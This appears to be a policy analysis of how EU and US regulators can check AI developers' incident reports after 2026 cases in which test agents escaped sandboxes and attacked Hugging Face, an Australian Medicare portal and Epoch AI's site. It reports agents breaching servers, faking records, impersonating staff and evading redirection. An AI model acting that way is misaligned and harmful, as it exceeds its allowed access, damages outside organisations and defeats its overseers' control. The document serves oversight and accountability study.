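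| Staff did not recognise the alert | The alert itself, the messages staff sent about it, and interviews | The developer and its employees |
| The flaw is closed | Repeated runs of the same model against the repaired store | The developer, unless it gives others access |
| Public models are unaffected | The same test on released models, with and without the product's safeguards | Anyone with an account can run part of it, but only the developer can switch off the safeguards |

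The flaw is the easiest part of the explanation to confirm, because the software either has it or does not. The network logs contain no evidence for the statement about training, but an official who has confirmed the flaw may be tempted to trust that statement too. The explanation also omits whether agents had escaped before. To find out, the official would need the logs of earlier tests and some assurance that the developer had searched all of them. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed the transcripts that recorded its fourth breach.

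### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a less formal "structured dialogue" with the provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

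The provider must hand over the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, including its records of serious incidents. *Article 91*, as reproduced by RGPD, also lets the Commission request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". That could include the alert in the invented case and staff messages about it, since both are relevant to whether the provider managed its risks properly. Training records are also relevant, because a provider has to assess the sources of systemic risk.

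Trade secrecy is a poor ground for refusing a request, because the Act already protects secrets that providers give to the authorities. A better argument is that the Commission does not need the information to assess compliance. After a breach, the Commission probably needs internal messages about the test, but a request for every message the safety team sent that year might go too far.

A provider could also refuse to answer questions about a model it never released, arguing that the Act exempts research and testing. The Commission might reply, as unnamed sources told Bloomberg, that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research despite the exemption. No court has ruled on this.

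In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents from a company but may not force it to admit an infringement. If the same principle applies to the AI Act, the Commission could ask OpenAI who approved the restart of its tests on 7 July and what that person knew, but it probably could not demand an answer to "Why did you fail to manage this risk?" A regulator that wants to know the cause would therefore do better to request the relevant records and work it out itself.

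Article 91 is also better suited to collecting existing evidence than to producing new evidence. A developer that has never trained a comparison model without the suspected rewards has no result to hand over, and it could argue that a request for information cannot require it to run an expensive experiment. A request cannot recover transcripts that the developer has deleted, either.

The AI Office has wider powers over certain AI systems, including those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, it can interview people and inspect premises, according to Mondaq, which lists neither power for the models themselves. If the AI Office lacks these powers over models, it would have to rely mainly on documents to check the claim that staff did not recognise an alert, unless the staff agreed to talk. That would be a serious gap, because people may remember doubts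 or pressure that they never wrote down.

### Testing the model itself

If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks, and to appoint independent experts for the work. The evaluators can ask for access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send prompts to the model and receive answers) or other technical means, including source code. The provider must comply or face a fine.

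With this access, experts could replay an attack under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They could also repeat the test on released models to check the developer's assurance about its products.

API access alone may not be enough, because the developer could leave filters in place that block the behaviour, and the experts would have to trust that the model answering them was the one involved in the incident. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission also envisaged access to model weights and hosting infrastructure in its draft rules for these evaluations. Experts could use the weights to run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters, and use the infrastructure access to check which version the developer was running.

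The European Commission adopted the final rules as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information.

Even with full access to a model, regulators could not work out all of its training history. Experts can show that a model tends to break out of sandboxes, but they cannot tell from its weights which actions were rewarded in training. To learn how the model acquired the tendency, they would need the training records or a second model for comparison.

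The Hugging Face breach would be a hard case. OpenAI has locked away the model mainly responsible, so evaluating the models it sells would not directly test that one. OpenAI could argue that the Commission has no right to evaluate a model the company never placed on the market. It could also object that running the model again is dangerous. That concern is reasonable, but it does not justify refusing all access, because the experts could work on OpenAI's premises, on computers not connected to any network.

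### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Commission can also act on a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises on general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if a simple majority of its members approves. The alert must identify the provider and state the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures to reduce the risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

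As a milder option, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf if at least a third of the panel's members agree. It must substantiate its request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

Most of the panel's members work in academia, and others come from independent research, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. They sign confidentiality declarations, so the Commission could in principle show them material that a developer would not publish. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, self-improving AI systems and the difficulty of monitoring models. The panel could make the Commission less dependent on developers by alerting the AI Office to evidence from outside researchers. But its members cannot enter a lab or demand transcripts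 themselves, so they may have little to put in an alert before an incident becomes public.

Companies that build products on another firm's model may also complain to the AI Office, under Article 89(2), that the model's provider has broken the Act. Such a company might notice that the model behaves differently from the description in its documentation, which could give the Commission a reason to ask for the underlying tests.

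### What the Commission has asked so far

On 31 July, two days before the Commission could enforce the Act against these providers, its officials said they expected more information from OpenAI and Anthropic and would decide whether to "follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The formal requests followed within a month. They must have gone out by 26 August, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman that day as saying that more than 30 companies had already received them. Mondaq dates them slightly later, to 29 August. Virkkunen later said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions, and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data.

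On 9 October, in opening remarks to the Scientific Panel, she said the safety requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as Constantin quotes her. She did not name the recipients in that speech, but she has confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

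The press has added details that the Commission has not confirmed. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient before sending its requests. Constantin repeats this but says TNW had not verified it. Euronews did not say what was missing, so its report is not evidence that the companies had left out causes. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, summarising a report by the news site Euractiv, describes questions about protecting models from theft, the access that outside evaluators receive, and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations.

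These requests mostly concerned the companies' general practices. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked a complete picture. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a spokesperson said the Commission had also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

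Bloomberg's sources say this outreach took place in October, but Virkkunen's date is probably right because she gave it herself only three days after the questions went out. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. No official has confirmed that date, but the Commission said in early December that it had received replies and was assessing them.

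The Commission has asked which models were involved and what the developers changed afterwards. None of its publicly described questions directly addresses why the models attacked other companies or what their training had rewarded, though the full requests are not public and may go further. A company could answer the known questions by describing its fixes, unless it had to justify each change by the cause it was meant to address. The question about monitoring is promising, because a developer that cannot follow its models' reasoning will struggle to establish why they misbehaved.

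### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They supervise about 10 developers of advanced models, and a single incident can involve millions of records. After its August discovery, Anthropic had 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Reading them at one minute each would have taken all 40 staff more than two years of full-time work.

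The AI Office would have to use a language model to read the transcripts, as Anthropic did. If it used the developer's own model, it would be relying on the company it was checking, and perhaps on a model related to the one that had misbehaved. A competitor's model would reduce that problem, though the developer might object to a rival's system reading its transcripts. An openly available model run on the AI Office's own computers would keep the records private but might miss more.

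The European Commission plans to fund a new EU capacity for evaluating models and expects it to be working in 2027, which would probably be too late for the first review of the summer's incidents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. Virkkunen has acknowledged that advanced models are increasingly hard to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time.

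### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the best example so far of outsiders checking a developer's account. The three investigators were able to challenge OpenAI's explanation of the motive because they had read the agents' reasoning themselves. An official who had only OpenAI's July statements could not have done that.

OpenAI voluntarily gave the investigators access for six days, after agreeing to the dates and the questions they would examine. Those questions did not cover training, and OpenAI had restricted access to the model mainly responsible for the behaviour. The investigators could therefore check what the agents did and much of what the agents wrote about their reasons, but not the claim about training, which matters most for predicting whether the behaviour will return.

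They also depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. Investigators who depend on a company for its records can look for gaps and contradictions, but they cannot easily tell whether the records are complete. One way to check was to compare the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs, since every attack recorded on its servers should have had a matching action in some agent's transcript. That comparison works only for actions that reached a victim, so it would not reveal a missing discussion among the agents.

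METR's later agreement with Anthropic allowed eight weeks and let employees share confidential information. This makes it better suited to questions about staff and training, because investigators often discover whom to ask only after reading the records.

Control over publication matters as much as access. OpenAI, for example, had the right to approve METR's GPT-5 report. A company with that right can legitimately remove passwords and details that would help attackers, but it could also remove an embarrassing cause of the failure. An investigator could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the topics that were cut, or by giving a regulator the uncut version.

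GovAI describes the investigations after the summer's breaches as limited and voluntary, and says they left important questions unanswered. It recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specify which data developers must preserve. EU law does not currently require outside investigations. The Commission could appoint people like the METR and Redwood investigators as experts under Article 92, and OpenAI could not then choose their questions. But Article 92 concerns the evaluation of a model, so to learn why staff let a test continue, the Commission would still need answers under Article 91 or the cooperation of the people involved.

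### Evidence the developer does not hold

An agent that reaches the internet leaves traces on other companies' computers. OpenAI could not have altered Hugging Face's logs, for example, so officials could compare its account of the July attack with the victim's.

More evidence emerged on 25 September, a month after OpenAI's technical report, when researchers at Parse, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, published their own reconstruction of the attack. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, they found that the agents had created nearly one million shortened web links for the attack between 9 and 13 July. The agents had also tried to use another AI model to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, and to reach Hugging Face's private messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers could not confirm that all these attempts had succeeded.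 OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

A regulator could use such a reconstruction to test how complete a developer's report was. If outsiders found a whole method of attack that the report omitted, the AI Office could ask whether the developer had known about it, which is harder to answer vaguely than a general question. The developer might honestly have missed the method, which would show that its investigation had gaps.

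Outside traces are much weaker evidence of cause. Parse could count links, but the links did not show why an agent made them or what behaviour OpenAI had rewarded in training. Traces can also be hard to connect to a developer. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but did not know whose agents had carried it out until OpenAI told it. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions to the companies that run them. Without these, a victim with excellent evidence may not know which company to ask for the rest.

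Employees can also help, because they know which documents exist. The AI Incident Database lists a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns about its newest models months before the breach, and that the executives ignored them. If the report is right, those emails would help show whether missed warnings were an organisational cause. The Commission could request them by date and recipient, and OpenAI would find it much harder to leave out a specific email than a general concern.

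### Auditors and the American states

The American state laws rely less on official evaluations and more on the developer's own disclosures, though Illinois' SB 315 adds independent compliance audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its safety framework after an incident, for example by confirming that staff had paused a test when the framework required it. But a compliance audit need not establish that the developer's explanation is true. The auditor can ask to see a root cause analysis if the framework requires one, but a short memo might pass if it requires only a "review".

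California lawmakers have proposed rules for the auditors themselves. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, introduced the same year, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Certification could give developers a strong reason to accept outside scrutiny, but it could also lead them to favour the most lenient certifier. How well the scheme worked would therefore depend heavily on whether the state withdrew approval from bodies that missed serious problems.

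Enrolment or certification alone would not guarantee the evidence needed to support a causal claim. An auditor who visits once a year may arrive after the developer has deleted the transcripts or retrained the model. To check an explanation of a particular failure, the auditor would need access soon after it happened, the right to speak to staff, and enough technical skill to repeat the developer's experiments.

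California may not yet have enough people who can test models and examine developers' claims. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the range of organisations able to do this work. They also treat how to triage incident information as an important early decision. If officials receive many short reports and cannot tell which to investigate, longer reports alone will not solve the problem.

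The careers of the people behind the Carnegie report show how few experts there are. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Another now works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. The state has to compete for these experts with the companies whose explanations it needs to check.

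## What happens to developers that report late, thinly or falsely

A developer can break a reporting duty by sending no report, sending one late, leaving out something the law requires, or writing something untrue. Suppose the invented agent that used an open network route had then shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient had died. The developer reports the route but not the training reward that its engineers know encouraged the agent to look for one. That report could be complete in California but is probably incomplete in the European Union. If the developer adds that it has removed the cause of the incident, the report may be false in both places.

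### What each law punishes

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules. A provider that never reports a serious incident, or reports it after undue delay, breaks Article 55 and risks a fine. Since negligence is enough, the Commission would not have to prove that the provider meant to hide anything. It could fine a provider whose report was wrong because the lawyers who wrote it had not asked the engineers what they knew.

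Article 101 also covers a provider that ignores a request for information or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Those words appear in the clause on requests, so they most naturally apply to answers, not to incident reports that a provider sends unprompted. A false incident report would probably break Article 55 anyway, but a provider that leaves a known cause out of its report can argue that Article 55 does not mention causes. The Commission can defeat that argument by formally asking why an agent attacked another company, because an answer without the known cause would plainly be incomplete.

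Breaking the Code of Practice is not in itself a ground for a fine, but the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount of any fine. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine, though a signatory that skipped the root cause analysis it promised is unlikely to get credit for having promised it.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out California's penalties for a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as required, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to publish or send a required document, or breaks its own safety framework. A report that misses the 15-day deadline or lacks a date does not meet the reporting requirements. The report does not have to give the incident's cause, but if the developer's framework promised a root cause analysis and nobody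 carried one out, the state could penalise the developer for breaking its framework.

The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must also report. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a frontier model, lose control of it and stay silent without risking a penalty under this section.

| Breach | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Punishable | Punishable |
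| Late report | Punishable if the delay was undue | Punishable after 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Incomplete report | Punishable if the missing information was relevant | Punishable if one of the four required items is missing |
| False report | Punishable, even if the provider was only negligent | Punishable if it misleads about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
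| Known cause left out | Disputed for an incident report, punishable in an answer to a direct question | Not punishable in itself |

California's law was stricter in draft. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception, limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. A developer that leaves the cause out of its report is probably no easier to punish in New York than in California.

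### The penalties for a $20 billion company

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The table shows these limits, and New York's, for a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual turnover.

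| Law | Maximum | Share of turnover | Time the developer needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |

California would have to prove 600 violations to match the maximum European fine, and New York would have to prove 201. Even New York's original $30 million penalty would have equaled only about 13 hours of this developer's turnover.

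The maximum penalty for a late report depends on what counts as a violation. If a report that arrives 30 days late is one violation, California can recover at most $1 million, but if each day counts separately, it can recover up to $30 million. The penalty section does not settle this. Counting the late report as one violation is the more natural reading, since legislatures that want a daily penalty usually write one into the law.

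The European figure is a maximum, and a typical fine could be far lower. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. The maximum is also based on the previous year's turnover, so for a fast-growing company it is a smaller share of current turnover. If the invented developer doubled its turnover to $40 billion in the year of the decision, the maximum would still be $600 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover.

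A developer deciding whether to report an incident would also consider how likely it was to be caught hiding it. If it put that risk at one in ten, the expected penalty for one hidden incident would be at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. The Californian amount is too small to influence a company of this size, though the company might still report because it feared losing customers or thought reporting was right.

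In serious cases, the Commission can go beyond fines and restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq notes. For a developer with many European customers, that could quickly cost more than a fine of 3% of turnover.

### Where enforcement stood in early December 2026

By early December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic two information requests each and had penalised neither, according to KultureGeek. It was still assessing their replies and had not announced the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expected in December or January.

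The Commission can open proceedings without having found an infringement. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so a fine seems unlikely until well into 2027. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. It might then punish the companies for running dangerous tests and never decide whether their incident reports were late or incomplete. In that case, other developers would learn little about what a report must contain. The companies could also invoke the research exemption. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading of the Act to lead to the first legal disputes.

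OpenAI may have a further defence for its earliest report. It told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach in July, before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids penalties for conduct that took place before the penalty applied. The Commission could reply that the duty to report had already applied for a year, and that a provider keeps breaking it until it corrects an incomplete report. The Commission would not need this argument for a false answer to its formal requests, because it sent them all after 2 August. The November answers are therefore probably a greater legal risk for OpenAI than the July report.

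Any penalty would also have political consequences. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that the proceedings could increase tensions with Washington. The Commission may therefore want an unusually well-documented case before it fines anyone.

American authorities have opened inquiries too. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, a machine-written summary, says that Alabama is investigating the breaches. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry earlier that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).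 A senator cannot fine a company, but knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime. All these inquiries can go ahead whether or not the breaches met the reporting threshold in state law.

A victim who wanted to sue would face several obstacles. Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty under SB 53. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta argue that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. A victim could instead claim negligence, which does not require intent, and try to show that the developer had ignored earlier warnings. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim over the 2026 breaches. If such a claim went ahead, the victim could demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which might reveal more about causes than any of the incident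 reports.

### The Medicare portal: a month of silence and an email

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it had trouble finding the figure and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the government agency Services Australia runs. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote some files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

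Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face breach prompted the company to search its old training and test runs. OpenAI told nobody in Australia for another 29 days.

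During that time, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. OpenAI later faced criticism for not raising the breach at that meeting, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by *The Guardian*.

OpenAI finally wrote at 2.42 am on 10 September, sending five paragraphs about a "security vulnerability" to a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and did not notice the message until the following afternoon. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinators nine days after the email. The agency was responsible for some of that delay, but a phone call to a senior official would probably have avoided most of it.

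The email was also inaccurate on at least one important point. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials", but its public statement on 29 September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Perhaps OpenAI's investigators found them after sending the email, or perhaps OpenAI used the word differently in the two documents. Either way, Services Australia spent part of September with less reason to change its passwords than it should have had. If a provider made the same mistake in answering a request from the European Commission, the Commission could fine it for negligently supplying incorrect information.

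Prime Minister Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, and OpenAI apologised six days later. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists three more bodies whose websites OpenAI's models had accessed: a crime statistics office in New South Wales, Victoria's health department and a national health research institute. These cases were less clear-cut. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI was unsure how much of that information was meant to be public. The material from the national institute appears to have been public already.

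OpenAI said the immediate cause was the model's difficulty in finding the figure. It said it had blocked live internet access in these research environments and replaced it with stored copies of web pages, and that its current monitoring would have caught the activity. In the statement as reported by IT-Online, OpenAI does not explain why a model with a question about skin medicine started attacking a server instead of reporting that it could not find the answer.

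On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email.

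A member of the committee asked Kwon whether OpenAI had used AI to write that email. Kwon did not think so but offered to check. According to HotNews.ro, *The Guardian* then reported that the company's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, and that people had reviewed and sent the final version. Those reviewers approved a claim about credentials that OpenAI later contradicted, which matters more than the use of AI.

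OpenAI's explanation for the delay has some merit. A company that reports on the first day will get things wrong and may alarm people whose records nobody touched. But an investigation that keeps finding new facts can delay the first warning indefinitely. If the EU Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it did. It could have corrected the details later.

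OpenAI has since acted faster, alerting the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations worldwide and that its search costs more than $500,000 a day. Two days of searching therefore cost about as much as California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident.

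Australia had not penalised OpenAI by early December. The government set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and began examining whether the breach had broken any laws. It was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. Information Age expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Cruise: punished for what it left out

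American authorities have already punished one AI developer for an incomplete account of an accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day and played a video of the accident. Its staff did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that the staff had relied on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing that part clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic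 Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

Four authorities acted:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- The California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and required Cruise to submit a plan for improving its reporting.
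- The Justice Department announced a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge while it met their conditions.

The Justice Department treated Cruise's report as false because it left out the most serious part of the accident, even though its description of the first impact was broadly accurate. The offence is not specific to cars, so an AI developer that deliberately left a major event out of a report to a federal investigation, such as one by the FTC, could face the same charge.

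The case offers much less support for punishing a developer that omits a cause. The dragging was part of what happened, and officials could see that it belonged in the report without knowing why the software did it. The engineering firm Exponent later found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over. None of the four authorities punished Cruise for failing to provide that explanation in the first days. If OpenAI had told a federal investigator about the attack on Hugging Face but not about the agents' attempts to fake their records, its omission would have been fairly similar to Cruise's. Leaving out only its suspicion that training was to blame would have been much less similar.

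The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, little more than the maximum for two violations of SB 53. The permit suspension hurt Cruise far more, because it took the company's driverless cars off California's roads. California cannot do the same to a frontier developer under SB 53, since a company needs no permit to train or release a model.

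## Should developers be made to report causes? The arguments

A frontier developer in California that knows exactly why its agents attacked another company may still leave the reason out of its incident report. Several researchers want to change this. Others fear that a duty to explain would produce guesses, discourage testing and give lawyers evidence against the most open companies.

### The proposal

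After a serious test failure, a developer would have to tell the regulator why it happened as well as what it has changed since. Some objections apply only to stricter versions, so the terms matter:

- A failure is serious if the model attacks an outside system, breaks out of its sandbox or deceives its developer, even if nobody suffers harm.
- The developer reports the causes it knows of or suspects, says how confident it is in each, and corrects the report when it learns more.
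- It states which cause each repair addresses.
- The report goes to the regulator, which may keep it confidential.

American federal agencies already ask for something similar, but compliance is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.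 The agencies want a root cause analysis afterwards, and stronger controls before the system restarts.

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how much wider this is than the state laws. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Nobody was harmed and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic, so this was probably not a critical safety incident under state law. Hoefer thinks it looks very much like a control incident. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

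### The argument for it

The case for a legal duty runs as follows:

1. A regulator needs to judge whether a failure is likely to happen again.
2. It can judge a repair only if it knows which cause the repair addresses.
3. The developer holds most of the evidence about the cause.
4. Developers do not reliably volunteer what they know.
5. Other developers may have the same problem and will not look for it until someone tells them.
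6. The law should therefore require the developer to report the cause, and let the regulator pass on what others need.

The claim about repairs is slightly too strong. An agent on a computer with no network connection cannot reach the internet, whatever its training rewarded, and a regulator can confirm the connection is missing without explaining the agent's motives. But developers rarely cut agents off completely, because agents need software packages and customers will want the finished model online. When containment is partial, the cause still matters. OpenAI, for example, rebuilt its package store in early July, and its agents had a new message board about a day after the tests restarted.

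Developers of closed models hold most of the evidence. Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* contrasts this with aviation, where investigators, not the manufacturer, get the flight recorder after an accident. Developers of openly available models may hold only part of the evidence. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that such models, running on local machines, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. If a worm like that escaped from a test, the person running the test would have the transcripts and the model's developer would have the training records, so a reporting duty on the developer alone would explain only part of what happened.

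Developers in Manifold Security's sample did not usually volunteer a full account of the root cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more than most, so the argument for requiring disclosure applies mainly to other companies, and to these two if they become less willing to publish.

Recent evidence suggests that different organisations' failures can share a cause. In October, a testing company called Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they identified it as a copy and twice returned to the live site.

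OpenAI had blamed impossible tasks and persistent models for the Hugging Face attack in August, so the two incidents probably had a cause in common, which is consistent with the argument. But Trajectory created similar conditions even though OpenAI had already published its explanation. Telling others about a cause may achieve little unless every tester is required to check for it.

### Who explains a failure in other industries

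Operators of American nuclear plants have a duty very like the proposed one. Section 50.73 of the federal nuclear regulations, as it stood in 2025, gives an operator 60 days after discovering a reportable event to send a written report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The report must give "the cause of each component or system failure or personnel error, if known". It must also describe the planned corrective actions and mention any similar earlier events at the plant that the operator knows of. Operators must report some events even if they harmed nobody, such as a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working.

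By the time the NRC adopted section 50.73 in 1983, the nuclear industry had seen the harm that can follow when causes aren't shared. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same thing could happen elsewhere, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and the reactor partly melted.

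A reactor is easier to explain than a language model. It has a parts list and written limits for each safety system, so the operator can usually find, remove and examine the failed component. No component of a language model corresponds to a tendency to break out of sandboxes. If the NRC does not accept the operator's explanation, it can also order the plant to shut down, whereas a frontier developer in the United States needs no licence.

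In aviation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires a state authority independent of the airline and the manufacturer to investigate the causes of an accident. The authority should finish within 12 months if possible. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and under the annex, naming a cause does not imply fault or liability. Küsters points out that these investigations also cover test flights, which makes aviation a better model than the AI Act for failures that happen before a product reaches the market.

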